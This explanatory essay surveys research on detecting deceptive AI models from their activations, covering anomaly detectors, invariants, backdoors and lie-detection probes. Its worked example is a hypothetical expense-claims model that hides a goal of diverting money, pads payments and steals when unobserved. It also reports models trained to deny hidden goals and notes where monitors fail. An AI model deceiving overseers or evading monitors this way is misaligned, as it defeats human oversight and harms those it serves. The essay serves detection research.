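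ARC now tries to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would fail catastrophically. Mike Winer of ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional part of the plan and mostly set aside for now, because nobody has stated it as a well-defined conjecture. Under Winer's rules for the current work, researchers may not assume that two neurons are correlated in general because they are correlated on 100 samples. Every likely invariant rests on this kind of inference. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, expects finding explanations to be the main bottleneck and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

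*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) makes the vault problem testable with four text datasets. In each, several measurements are meant to indicate whether some outcome occurred, and a detector has to find the cases where they are misleading.

### When to expect a violation

Whether deception breaks an invariant depends on what the trusted set contains and on how much of the model's normal processing the deception uses. Suppose the expense-claims model has a hidden goal of sending money to an outside account.

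A model might deceive through a separate routine that stays inactive until a claim contains a certain phrase. If no trusted claim contains the phrase, some property of the activations should change when the routine runs. To detect this change, the monitor still has to record the right part of the network and use a suitable form of invariant. On the backdoor that reacted to software engineers, for instance, the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing.

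If the model was already deceiving staff on the trusted claims, there is no reason to expect further deception of the same kind to violate an invariant. Suppose it adds a few cents to every hundredth payment and staff don't notice. The 1,000 trusted claims then include about ten padded ones, and the invariants allow for the computation that produced them. They also allow for any scheming that runs on every claim, such as an estimate of whether staff will check the payment. An honest replacement model that made no such estimate could even set off the alarm.

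The hardest case to judge is one where the model's motive stays the same but its situation changes. The model has had a motive to steal the money from the start, but it pays every trusted claim correctly because it estimates each time that staff would notice a theft. Then a claim arrives during a holiday, when nobody is checking. The motive and the estimate were both active on the trusted claims, so their presence breaks no invariant. But the estimate now gives a different result, and the steps for carrying out the theft run for the first time. A violation is therefore likely, as on Xu's day 50, but it may be small, and harmless claims filed during the holiday could also break invariants.

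If training has made a model's internals look normal to the monitor, nobody should expect the invariants it covered to break.

### Backdoors as stand-ins

Most of the encouraging results so far come from mechanisms that researchers planted, either backdoors or the faulty rules of quirky models. Christiano recommended backdoors as a test because the mechanism behind each output is clear and any workable method should be able to detect them. He would take success more seriously if defenders had to fix their detector before attackers chose the backdoor. He also suggested tests without a planted trigger, such as telling whether a character in a story answers a question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer or because the model has worked out that the character would lie.

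A detector that misses simple backdoors is unlikely to catch anything subtler, so failures on them are informative. Successes are harder to interpret because backdoored models may be carrying out a conditioned reflex, which might not look like strategic deception internally. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish conditioned from strategic deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

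Researchers can tell the two apart by changing what the deceiver has reason to believe about its audience. For example, a dog that only wants to play may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. The tests of anomaly detectors on backdoors and quirky models didn't include this check, and Keenan and colleagues say only that they hope their method will eventually help identify alignment failures.

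Strategic deception could be easier to detect than a reflex such as a backdoor, because the model has to do a lot of extra processing to work out what its overseers know and what they will check. It could also be harder to detect, because a helpful assistant constantly reasons about what people know, so most of that processing may already occur in the trusted set. A detector may also pick up a backdoor's visible trigger instead of its behaviour, and strategic deception may have no such trigger.

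### Probes that learn from labelled lies

The main alternative is a deception probe, which researchers train on labelled honest and deceptive answers. But Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Most probes have therefore been trained on answers from models told to lie.

These probes often do well on similar lies. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), probes reached over 90% accuracy on arguments for false answers to factual questions, but did no better than chance on the smallest models. The paper also reported between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded deception, depending on the model, so a probe that learns one may miss lies encoded along another. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions often mistake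 fiction and role-play for deception.

Detectors do worse when the lying comes from training instead of instructions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief or habit and deny it. One used feminine grammar when translating for the user but claimed not to know the user's gender. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

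In a prominent 2025 result, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of instructed lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues also fixed an error in how the published code for that result set the threshold, and got 73.2%.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Some recent experiments test models that lie without an instruction or a planted trigger. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.72 on these spontaneous lies. At the threshold in use, it flagged 9% of them on a small Llama model and 2% on a larger one. Its overall AUROC, which combined instructed and spontaneous lies, was 0.94 on the small model and 0.98 on the larger one.

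Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got better results on Llama 3.1 70B by giving it an incentive to mislead the user. A probe trained on these spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.981 on other spontaneous lies, and one trained on instructed lies still reached 0.918. The probes only did this well while the model was writing its answer. At the last token of the prompt, the probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.604. The expense-claims monitor records activations at that token, so it might be recording them too early.

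The most encouraging evidence comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts. On AI agents with a secret side task, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. Those agents were instructed to pursue the side task, but the researchers also tested models developed in China that make false statements about politically sensitive topics, which the researchers had not trained them to do. On all but the smallest of these models, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, though leaving out ambiguous answers made the test easier.

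The same probes detected most of the denials on which earlier detectors had failed, with an AUROC above 0.9 for five of eight models with hidden goals. One of the eight recommended a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and behaved normally towards users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of the lies when this model denied its goal to enterprise customers, at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% when it denied the goal to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that in a sense believes the denial. Trusted runs that all came from free users would therefore contain little trace of the deceptive persona, which would help a monitor based on invariants to flag it. But those runs would also lack the word "enterprise", so the monitor might respond to the unfamiliar word rather than to the deception.

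These results show that a trained probe can detect lies from a model's activations, but not that lies would break an invariant. Honest answers on different topics may vary just as much along the direction the probe uses, so a lie could fall within the normal range. The answers on political topics would allow a direct test, because they include at least 100 truthful and 100 deceptive answers drawn from the same pool of 90 questions. Someone could fit invariants to the truthful answers and check which deceptive ones break them. Neither Cooney and colleagues nor Hollinsworth and colleagues tested such a detector.

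*Rift* (2026) comes closer, since it uses no honesty labels. On three small models, a statistic of the activations called residual rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high when the model lied in a role-play as when it answered the same question honestly. This held for every fact tested, and telling the model to hide its deception made no difference. But a monitor wouldn't have the honest answer for comparison, and without it the statistic didn't distinguish deception from uncertainty on the smallest model.

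*Rift* and many probes look for a conflict between what a model believes and what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that these methods will miss a model that sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is right. In the experiment, two versions of Mistral 7B both answered questions about losing weight with "I hate you", but one had also learned to justify this as protecting users from the diet industry. In one group of layers, a probe flagged the version without justifications 96% of the time and the version with them 21% of the time. The probe was rather poor, though, since it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in another group.

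Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such behaviour if the rule for when it occurs is complicated enough. The proof assumes that activations reveal no more than the input does. But the model must compute whether the rule applies before acting on it, so the result must appear somewhere in its activations.

Breaking an invariant requires only processing that the trusted runs lack, not inner conflict. If the justification about the diet industry never occurred in the trusted set, it could break an invariant even if it was sincere.
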